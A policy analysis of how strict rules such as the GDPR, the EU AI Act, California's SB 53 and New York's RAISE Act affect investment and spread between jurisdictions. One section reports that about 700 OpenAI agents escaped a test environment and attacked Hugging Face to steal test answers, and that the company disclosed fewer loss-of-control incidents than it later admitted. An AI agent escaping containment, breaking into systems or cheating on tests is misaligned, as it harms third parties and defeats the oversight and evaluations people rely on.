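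UNCTAD also asked 99 investment promotion agencies, the public bodies that try to attract foreign companies, to choose up to three external factors that had most affected investment in their countries over the previous three years. Geopolitical tension or conflict came first (76 per cent), followed by the global slowdown (58 per cent), uncertainty about trade policy (54 per cent) and changes in major economies' subsidies and industrial policies (30 per cent). Only 15 per cent chose climate or sustainability regulations, the option closest to a safety rule.

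The survey can't show that AI rules are unimportant, because UNCTAD did not offer them as an option, nor data protection, product safety or a country's reputation for good supervision. The question was about external factors across all industries, so an agency had little reason to mention its own government's laws. The respondents were also agencies that court investors, not the investors themselves. Half of the agencies reported that projects had relocated to their country, and 31 per cent reported that projects had left. Some companies can evidently change their minds about location, at least for trade or political reasons.

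Governments compete for investment largely with money. UNCTAD counted a record 229 new national investment measures in 2025. Of these, 73 per cent favoured investors, and half of the favourable ones were incentives such as tax breaks and subsidies. Even the EU, which has done more than most to regulate AI, looks beyond regulation for ways to fund it. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) presents a study whose recommendations concern Europe's capital base, the involvement of large companies and better links between parts of the industry.

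### What happened to European start-ups after the GDPR

The best-studied case of how a strict digital rule affects investment is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018. If people value privacy, a strict privacy law might have made European start-ups more attractive to investors. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman tested this in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021).

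They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place that adopted a rule with the change in a place that did not. Suppose that after the EU adopts a rule, the number of deals falls from 50 to 45 there and rises from 100 to 110 in the United States. If deals in the EU had also risen by 10 per cent, there would have been 55, so the estimated effect of the rule is 10 fewer deals, or about 18 per cent. The estimate is reliable only if the two places would have followed the same trend without the rule.

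Using data on venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019, Jia, Jin and Wagman estimated that the GDPR cut the number of monthly deals in EU start-ups by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. The loss was about 31 per cent for start-ups that relied heavily on data and 34 per cent for early-stage deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher. The larger loss among start-ups that relied on data makes the GDPR a more credible cause than a general European downturn, which would have been less likely to hit companies that handle personal data especially hard. The effect was largest in the GDPR's first six months.

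MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reported that, in an early version of the research, the economists could not tell whether the missing money had gone to American start-ups or stayed with investors. This uncertainty also limits the later versions, so a fall in Europe's share of investment does not show that capital moved to places with laxer rules.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates American investors from European ones, which makes it clearer who withdrew. It uses 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 to compare 24 European countries, including Britain, with the American states. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 per cent relative to deals in the United States, and the amounts invested fell by 13.2 per cent. The estimated falls for deals led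 by EU investors, 13.0 and 4.5 per cent, were not statistically significant. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the paper, puts the loss of American money at about $1.6 billion a year.

Partnerships between American and EU investors also became about 37 per cent more likely, mostly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led. This suggests that American investors were partly worried about judging from a distance whether a start-up complied with an unfamiliar law. A local partner can help with that, and so can experience, which would explain why the American withdrawal eased over time. Some of the withdrawal therefore probably happened because the law was new and uncertain, rather than because it was strict.

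In the earlier version of the paper, anything that harmed European start-ups in general after May 2018 could have passed for an effect of the GDPR. The revised version, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), therefore adds a third comparison, between industries that depend heavily on personal data and industries that do not. A general European problem would affect both, whereas the GDPR should mainly affect the first. In the data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by a further 19.2 per cent. The effect still appears under this stricter test, but only for that type of deal.

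All these estimates come from an overlapping group of researchers, and two of them, Wagman and Jia, received support from the Data Catalyst Institute. The data also stop in 2019, too early to capture any reputation that European companies might have built slowly. There was one early sign of a gain in IAPP's *Academic report*, from an association of privacy professionals, which says that investment in European start-ups focused on privacy and security rose by 50 per cent after the GDPR. Wagman called this a possible long-term countervailing effect. But many such start-ups sell tools that help other companies comply, so their growth shows that a strict rule creates demand for compliance tools, not that customers will pay more for what the regulated companies make.

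The GDPR affects where companies locate even though it is a product rule, which a company cannot escape by moving. The likely reason is that young companies usually sell at home first. A Californian start-up can ignore Europe for years, while a French one must comply from its first customer. A product rule in the home market can therefore work much like a place rule for small companies. It should not do so for a developer that already sells worldwide, which is a reason to expect less effect on the largest AI companies than on start-ups.

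Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, reached a more favourable conclusion from patent data. Between 2015–17 and 2019–22, European applications for patents on privacy technology grew by 22.6 per cent and American ones by 47.4 per cent. When they kept only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, the EU led, with growth of 70.9 per cent against 44.2 per cent in the United States. They think Europe dropped low-value patents and kept the good ones. The filter may favour Europe, since a team spread across France, Germany and the Netherlands passes it and a team spread across three American states does not, but that alone would not explain faster growth. The patent result does not refute the investment result, because a law could plausibly discourage investors from funding new companies while encouraging established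 ones to invent privacy tools.

### Do environmental rules move factories?

Economists have asked the same question about pollution for much longer. They use the term "pollution haven" for a place that attracts dirty industries through lax rules. Michael Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) studied the American Clean Air Act, which imposed tighter controls on factories in counties that exceeded federal pollution limits. Greenstone estimated that between 1972 and 1987 these counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $37 billion of capital in polluting industries relative to other counties.

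These numbers overstate the loss to the country. If a factory expands in a clean county instead of a dirty one, the first gains what the second loses, and the difference between them grows by twice the amount that moved. But the loss was real for an official in the dirty county. The comparison is also unusually clear because all the counties shared a currency, a legal system and a national market, so a company could avoid the strict controls without giving up much else.

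The effects look smaller across countries. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato's review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), found that countries which move first with ambitious policies can see small negative effects on trade, employment and plant location in the short run. These effects fall mainly on industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, and they are small compared with general trends in production. This fits Cohen and Tubb's most common finding of no significant effect in either direction.

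This evidence suggests that strict rules repel AI investment most when a company can escape them by moving a short distance. A data centre can move from one American state to another and keep the same customers, courts and access to chips. An AI developer that leaves the United States loses much more, as Leicht argued about Anthropic. So differences in place rules should affect investment more between American states than between countries.

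The environmental studies are a warning for advocates of trust-based positioning. Polluting industries grew more slowly where controls were tight, even though residents benefited from cleaner air. Those residents were not the factories' customers, so they could not reward the factories by buying from them. Rules against AI catastrophes have the same problem, because they mostly protect people who are not the AI companies' customers.

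### Has the AI Act changed investment?

The AI Act's effect on investment is much harder to isolate than the GDPR's because the Act arrived during a venture capital boom, while the GDPR took effect in a fairly ordinary period. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024. In between, ChatGPT's popularity drew large sums to a few companies, most of them American.

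A crude difference-in-differences comparison with the United States would attribute to the AI Act a gap in European investment that mostly reflects the American boom. Stanford HAI reports that private AI investment grew by 160.2 per cent in the United States in 2025 and by 7.2 per cent in Europe. If Europe would have matched American growth without the Act, its investment was 59 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. But the same calculation gives a shortfall of 49 per cent for China, where investment grew by 32.2 per cent and the Act does not apply.

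Tomić and Dragičević made one of the few attempts at an estimate, though for patents and research spending instead of investment. They compared AI patent applications in 2016–20 with those in 2021 and found growth of 97.9 per cent in the EU against 78.6 per cent in the United States. This is weak evidence about the AI Act's effect, because the "after" period is a single year, three years before the EU adopted the law, and much of the research behind a patent filed in 2021 must have taken place before anyone had seen the proposal. A second method, which compared the EU with a weighted mixture of other countries that had previously followed a similar path, gave a small gain well within the range of chance.

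They also asked why the EU spends less on research than the United States, using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. Strictness of regulation accounted for about 2 per cent of the gap and was not statistically significant. Fragmented capital markets accounted for 51 per cent, the mix of industries for 48 per cent and public research spending for 34 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the causes overlap. Their measure of strictness was an OECD index of how far rules restrict competition in product markets, which has little to do with AI safety or privacy. The result is therefore better evidence that capital markets matter than that safety rules do no harm. It supports Abbou's view that growth finance is the main problem for German AI companies.

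Tomić and Dragičević also used patent data to study the movement of AI researchers, another kind of investment. European officials worry that Europe trains AI researchers and American companies employ them. In 2022 European organisations applied for about 98 AI patents with inventors living in the United States, while American organisations applied for about 77 with inventors living in the EU. Tomić and Dragičević concluded that talent flows towards Europe. But an inventor's address shows where the person lives, not where they came from, so a German researcher who has moved to California and works for an American company counts as an American inventor. European companies' laboratories in California would also add to the European total, even though they are investment that Europe has lost.

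### Separating strictness from everything else

Places with strict rules often attract a lot of investment. California has tougher environmental standards than most American states and receives most of the country's private AI money. The EU has a comprehensive AI law and leads in foreign projects. Wealth, size and skill can lead to both strict rules and investment, so these examples don't show that strictness helped. Rich voters tend to demand more protection, and governments with large markets can impose rules without fearing that companies will leave.

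Suppose a company would gain 20 from operating in a large, rich jurisdiction and 10 from operating in a small, poor one, before the cost of any rules. The rich jurisdiction's rules cost the company 3, and the poor one has no rules. The company chooses the rich jurisdiction, where it keeps 17, even though the rules made that jurisdiction less attractive. If the rules also earned the company a trust premium of 5, it would keep 22 and make the same choice. An observer who only counts where companies go would see investment flowing to the stricter jurisdiction in both cases, and could not tell whether the rules made it more or less attractive.

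Comparing a rich jurisdiction with a similar neighbour before and after it tightens its rules can show how the rules affect investment. Its investment should rise relative to the neighbour's if the premium for trustworthiness exceeds the cost of compliance, and fall if it does not. Researchers should also record when companies first expected the rule, since some will react to the announcement and others to enforcement. INFORMS reports that deals in European start-ups selling to consumers fell after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, two years before enforcement began.

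The third comparison in the revised GDPR paper separated industries by how heavily the law burdened them. Separating AI companies by their customers would help to detect a trust premium. Companies that sell to hospitals and banks should gain more from strict supervision than companies that make games, whose buyers care less about safety. If investment in the first group rose relative to the second after a jurisdiction tightened its rules, and no such change happened in a neighboring jurisdiction, trust would be a plausible cause. If investment fell equally in both groups, the rules would have acted only as a burden.

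The GDPR studies come closest to this test, and their results suggest that the law deterred investment. Investment fell most in consumer-facing start-ups, where a reputation for protecting privacy might have been expected to help most. But foreign rivals selling to the same Europeans also had to obey the law, so the studies are better evidence of what a product rule costs young companies than of whether the benefits of a strict place rule, backed by a respected supervisor, could outweigh its costs.

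## Did California's strict rules spread, and what did they cost the state?

California's limits on vehicle exhaust are product rules, like the GDPR, and have spread further than most state laws. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel used them to explain the California effect, his term for the spread of a large, strict jurisdiction's standards to others through trade and imitation. California's recent AI laws could show whether standards also spread this way when the regulated companies are the state's most prized employers.

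### How the car standards spread

California limited exhaust fumes before the federal government did, because of the smog in Los Angeles. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own limits for new cars but let California apply for a waiver to set stricter ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which now decides on waivers, must grant one unless it finds a specific fault, for example that California has no compelling need for its own standards. Since 1977 other states have been free to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of limits.

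Even two sets are expensive, because each design needs its own engineering and testing. Suppose a cleaner engine adds $200 to the cost of a car, and keeping a dirtier design for the laxer states costs $300 million a year. If a company sells 2 million cars a year in those states, using the cleaner engine in all of them would cost $400 million, so it keeps both designs. If some of those states adopt California's standard and only 1 million sales remain outside it, the switch costs $200 million and the company drops the dirtier design. Each state that adopts the standard reduces the cost of using the cleaner engine in the remaining states.

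Vogel also showed how the standards spread through politics. In 1990 Congress raised the national limits to California's level and again let California go further, and by 1994 twelve eastern states wanted California's newest standards. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for the American market supported stricter European rules, while French and Italian makers of small cars resisted them. By 2024 about 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's vehicle standards.

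The standards applied to cars sold in California, wherever they were built, so they gave carmakers little reason to leave the state or move there. Car buyers bore most of the cost. Tesla earned large sums by selling surplus clean-car credits to other carmakers, but it could have done so wherever it built its cars, and it moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021.

In December 2024 the EPA granted a waiver for a rule that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars in California by 2035. Eleven other states had adopted the rule. In May 2025 Congress voted to cancel the waiver and two others for trucks. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority annul recent agency rules, although the Senate's parliamentarian and Congress's auditors had advised that a waiver was not a rule under the Act. President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025, and California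 and ten other states sued the same day.

Four truck makers then sued California to escape a 2023 agreement in which truck makers had promised to meet the state's standards whatever the courts decided. In October 2025 a federal judge temporarily stopped the state from enforcing that agreement. The truck makers' change of mind shows a limit to the California effect. A company that wants a single design will choose the strict one while a large market requires it, but it may prefer the lax one once it can sell that design everywhere.

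### What California requires of AI developers

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, was strict. The legislature passed it in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, to write safety protocols before training and to undergo independent audits every year. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, whose report shaped a milder successor.

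Newsom signed that successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only listed kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

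All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

Companies can choose their own safety methods but must then follow what they have published (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*). The law does not let the state stop a release or send in an auditor. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

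### Did New York copy California upwards or downwards?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. It was modelled on SB 1047, and its original fines of $10 million and $30 million equal 10 and 30 per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, the amended version takes many passages almost word for word from SB 53.

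| | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Public report on each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
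| Its own whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership filing and fee to the regulator | No | Yes | No |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |

The amendments weakened New York's requirements where they mattered most for preventing a disaster. The first version would have required developers to withhold models that posed an unreasonable risk and to have an outsider check their compliance every year. Under the amended version, the state relies largely on what developers report about themselves. Phillips-Robins and Singer write that many people saw the change as a concession to the technology industry. In *The new frontier*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call the episode a remarkably rapid example of a "Sacramento Effect", named after California's capital. But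 unlike California's car standards, which led laxer states to tighten their rules, SB 53 led a stricter state to loosen its own.

New York did gain some requirements. Large developers must now send the regulator summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on those developers, can write further reporting rules, which California's agencies cannot do. The office might use this power to restore some of what the legislature removed.

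The amendments also changed which companies the law covers. The original version applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, and it included models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the output of a more powerful one. The amended version drops distillation and imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million. A developer that spends billions on training before its revenue reaches that level can therefore avoid those duties.

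Whether New Yorkers are worse off depends on what Hochul would have done without SB 53 to copy. She might have vetoed the RAISE Act, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, leaving New York with no such law, or she might have negotiated a version with audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that critics had worried about a patchwork of state rules. With SB 53 already written, Hochul could easily satisfy them by removing whatever it lacked from New York's bill.

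New York may still push companies toward stricter practices. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, another law firm's analysis, suggests that companies might design their incident-reporting procedures around New York's 72-hour deadline, because a single fast process is simpler than two separate ones. That would be the California effect in its original form, with New York setting the standard instead of California, though only for a reporting deadline.

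### Did companies leave?

Opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would drive the industry out of California. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state because of the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress, in an intervention that Pho (2026) calls unusual in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from Californians. Wiener replied that moving would not exempt companies from the bill, since it applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were.

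Objections to SB 53 were milder. Critics said it would burden developers and slow innovation, but *California's AI laws are setting national trend* (Maclachlan, 2025) reports that Anthropic endorsed it. The best-known talk of leaving California in 2025 was about OpenAI's legal structure rather than SB 53. In September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of the state if it blocked the company's plan to change that structure. OpenAI denied having plans to leave.

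No frontier developer is known to have left California over either bill. In October 2025 OpenAI promised to stay while negotiating its restructuring with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists the promise among the concessions he secured. Bonta could bargain for it because the state supervises charitable assets, and OpenAI began as a charity. The promise reflects that power and is weak evidence of whether OpenAI found California's AI laws attractive.

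Elon Musk's company xAI comes closest to an exception. In December 2025 it sued to block a separate Californian law that requires AI companies to disclose their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In 2026 xAI became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas. But Musk had announced SpaceX's move there in 2024, citing a Californian law about transgender pupils.

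The absence of departures does not disprove the warnings about SB 1047, because the bill never took effect. SB 53 is also a weak test, because it has been in force for less than a year and its requirements are so light that a company would save little by avoiding them.

The warnings may still have weakened California's standards. Maclachlan reports that Newsom, in his veto message, called the rules in SB 1047 too stringent and said they could slow the industry's growth in the state. Newsom often points out that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are based there. If he vetoed the bill for fear of losing them, threats to leave lowered the state's standards without any company having to move. A government trying to attract AI companies with strict rules would face the same threats, probably with fewer companies already based there.

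### Attempts in Washington to override the states

The federal government could end these state experiments by passing a law that overrides them (pre-emption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a five-year pause on most state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans looked for another way to pre-empt state laws that November. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against putting such a provision in the annual defence bill, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office), and that attempt also failed.

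Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some federal money and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state ones. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the FCC has the authority to override one. They also point out that a leaked draft named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not mention it. The administration apparently considered the law too mild to be worth fighting.

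Later proposals in Congress combined pre-emption with federal oversight. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft had become law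 by early December 2026.

Both drafts would go further than SB 53 in at least one respect, since SB 53 requires no audits and gives nobody the power to block a model. If Congress passed something like them, the states would lose their laws, but Americans could end up with stricter rules. The 1990 car legislation also raised national standards, but it left California free to go further, which neither draft does. SB 53 does prepare for a federal standard by letting the state accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal requirements are at least as strict.

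Courts could also limit state AI laws, because the US constitution restricts how far a state may burden trade between states. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks New York's RAISE Act has a better chance of surviving a challenge than California's SB 53, because the RAISE Act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no such limit.

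### Which other states followed?

By February 2026, legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced transparency bills that overlap with SB 53. New York is still the clearest example of a state that has enacted such a law.

California's wider influence is easy to overstate. Maclachlan quotes lawyers who see Californian ideas in the AI laws of Texas, Tennessee and other states. But Texas passed its general AI law in June 2025, before SB 53, and left enforcement to its attorney general alone. Tennessee protected singers' voices from AI imitation in March 2024, six months before Newsom signed California's laws on digital likenesses. Colorado's 2024 act, which legislators later postponed, deals with discrimination by AI systems and has little in common with SB 53. Several states were evidently responding to the same technology at the same time, and some acted before California.

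### What California does when something goes wrong

In an early test of SB 53, a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law in how it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026).

A much more serious incident followed in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment. The agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Pho reports that, according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law's loss-of-control category covers cases that cause injury or major property damage. The agents broke in to steal test answers and caused neither. Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill.

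California sued OpenAI anyway, on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that long predate AI: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to the public at large. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

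The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation. The more serious threat is a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from the practices in question. Such an order would work much like a place rule because it would govern what the company does inside its laboratories.

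The case also shows how little the state knew. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but admitted to more than 80 in a state investigation that included a subpoena. Bonta accuses the company of answering with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

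The suit is mixed evidence for customers judging California's oversight. The state was willing to sue one of its most valuable companies, which makes its oversight more credible, but it acted after the attack and under general laws that other states also have. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbots, and *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced that 15 states were demanding answers about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would not have escaped these claims by moving to Pennsylvania.

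### Why the rules hold in California, and whether they would elsewhere

Carmakers obeyed California because they wanted to sell cars there. Few had headquarters or factories in the state, so its influence over them depended almost entirely on the size of its market. With federal permission, that was enough to support strict rules for half a century. AI developers want Californian customers too, but nobody has tested how strict a rule they would accept to keep those customers. A ban on releasing dangerous models would have tested this, but Hochul removed it from the RAISE Act before it could take effect.

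California also has the developers' staff and most of the world's private investment in AI companies. This gives the state control that a distant market lacks. It can protect employees who report dangers and demand documents from a company's offices. Its product rules can also reach beyond the state when the makers are there. The lawyer Patricia Brum told Maclachlan that a Californian law requiring web browsers to let users refuse data collection would in practice affect consumers everywhere, because the companies that make browsers are mostly in California. But the state's leaders are also afraid of losing the staff and investment, which can make them more cautious about regulating.

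SB 53 survived more because its requirements are light than because of either of these advantages. Companies have had little to gain by leaving, and the White House dropped the law from its list of targets. The stricter bills failed in two of the country's largest state economies before any company had to decide whether to obey them.

A smaller place usually has neither the market nor the staff to impose strict rules of its own. Suppose a jurisdiction requires its own safety tests, which cost a developer $10 million a year, and the developer makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. It needs $50 million of sales there each year to cover the tests. That is $1.25 a person in a place with 40 million people, but $25 a person in a country of 2 million. If people there spend less than that, the developer would do better to withdraw its product. If the country only requires a copy of a report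 that the developer already publishes for California, and providing it costs $100,000 a year, the developer needs sales of just 25 cents a person.

Small jurisdictions can benefit from a large one's market power by copying its rules. No carmaker would design a car just for Vermont, which has fewer than 700,000 people, but Vermont could adopt California's standards because cars that met them already existed. Copying SB 53 would be similarly easy for a small country, as long as it could enforce the law. But like any product rule, the law would give developers no reason to move there.

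## Do European rules spread, and do they bring investment to Europe?

California's car standards spread because carmakers wanted customers in a large market. The EU has an even larger market and regulates far more products. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The spread is de facto when companies apply the rules to their business worldwide, and de jure when other governments copy them.

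People also use the term more loosely, to include compliance that EU law already requires. Several EU digital laws bind foreign companies that serve Europeans, so a Texan company with European customers must follow them when serving those customers. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* lists this separately from the other two, along with the EU's influence on treaties and technical standards.

### How the EU's privacy law spread

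The GDPR is the usual example of the Brussels effect. According to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, many of the world's websites adopted the EU's consent requests instead of building a separate process for Europeans. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, writes that Apple and Google were among the companies that adopted GDPR standards worldwide, and that the GDPR inspired other laws, including California's 2018 privacy law and Brazil's 2020 law.

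Companies followed the GDPR because they wanted a single process, while governments followed it because they wanted data to flow freely from Europe. The GDPR allows this only if the Commission finds that a country protects the data adequately. The AI Act has no equivalent condition, so a Brazilian developer can sell AI in Europe by meeting the Act's requirements, whatever Brazilian law requires.

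Even the GDPR did not spread completely. *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025), from the think tank Centre for European Reform, notes that Meta created a GDPR-compliant version of Facebook and Instagram, with paid subscriptions in place of targeted advertising, and did not offer it outside Europe. A company risks its reputation if it gives Europeans a benefit and denies it to others, but not if the change it withholds would annoy people.

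A calculation shows when a company will apply a European rule everywhere. Suppose it earns a profit of 20 in the EU and 60 elsewhere, and meeting the rule costs 5. If it sold the compliant product elsewhere, it would lose 2 because some customers there dislike the changes. Keeping a second product for those customers would cost 4. The first row of the table shows its profit under each choice, and the other rows each change one number.

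| | One compliant product everywhere | Separate product for the EU | Leave the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 73 | 71 | 60 |
| Compliant product loses 6 elsewhere | 69 | 71 | 60 |
| Compliance costs 25 | 53 | 51 | 60 |

The rule spreads only in the first row. In the second, Europeans get a separate product, and in the third they get no product.

### Do Bradford's conditions hold for AI models?

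Bradford set out five conditions for the de facto effect. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and stricter rules than others have. Its rules must apply to something that cannot move out of reach, and companies must find it hard to make one version for that jurisdiction and another for everyone else. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) checked the AI Act against these conditions shortly before the EU adopted it.

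The Act bans a few uses of AI and places duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and credit scoring. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or AI-generated content. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

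The EU's market is clearly large enough. CER notes that the EU takes about 30 per cent of the world's services imports, more than any other jurisdiction, and that Meta and Apple earn 22 and 24 per cent of their revenue in Europe. It adds that online services cannot make up for losing European users by selling more elsewhere, because an extra user costs them almost nothing and they already serve everyone they can. This argument is weaker for AI. Each answer from a model uses chips and electricity, and while chips are scarce, a developer that stops serving Europe can use its chips for other customers.

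The EU's capacity is more doubtful. Almada and Radu thought it sufficient, citing the EU's expert group on AI and its decades of experience with product safety. But the evaluation unit of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, had only 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

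Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, while California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. But the Act requires little beyond disclosure for most other AI systems. Almada and Radu noted that some jurisdictions had proposed stricter rules for particular uses, such as systems that recommend content online.

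Developers cannot avoid the Act by moving abroad, because it covers any AI system whose output is used in the EU. Almada and Radu point out that a provider can still avoid the high-risk rules by declaring that its own system poses no high risk, and no authority has to approve the declaration. Developers of general-purpose models have less discretion, because the computing threshold or a Commission decision determines whether a model has systemic risk.

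Whether companies can limit a change to Europe depends on what the rule requires. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities, or fixes a flaw in it, does so for users everywhere, and training a second frontier model just for Europe would be far too expensive. Almada and Radu add that smaller companies build on these models and cannot easily create European versions of them. But labels, warnings and features belong to the service around the model, which a developer can change for each country at little cost. Production is therefore hardest to divide under rules against catastrophic risks and easiest under rules about what users see, though companies may still use a cheap label everywhere if nobody objects to it.

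### What forecasters expected, and what has happened

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) before ChatGPT appeared, when the Act was still a proposal without rules for general-purpose models. They expected parts of it to have both a de facto and a de jure effect. They thought the de facto effect was most likely for high-risk products of large American companies, including medical devices and some software for managing workers, because building two versions of such a product can mean splitting it early in development and maintaining both. The proposal's high-risk category covered an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They also suggested that customers outside Europe might see EU compliance as a sign of trustworthiness, which would create a trust premium.

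Brookings was more cautious in the same year. It expected disclosure notices on chatbots to spread to most websites, and high-risk rules to spread where a single platform such as LinkedIn serves users worldwide. It did not expect a developer that builds hiring software for one employer at a time to follow European rules outside Europe.

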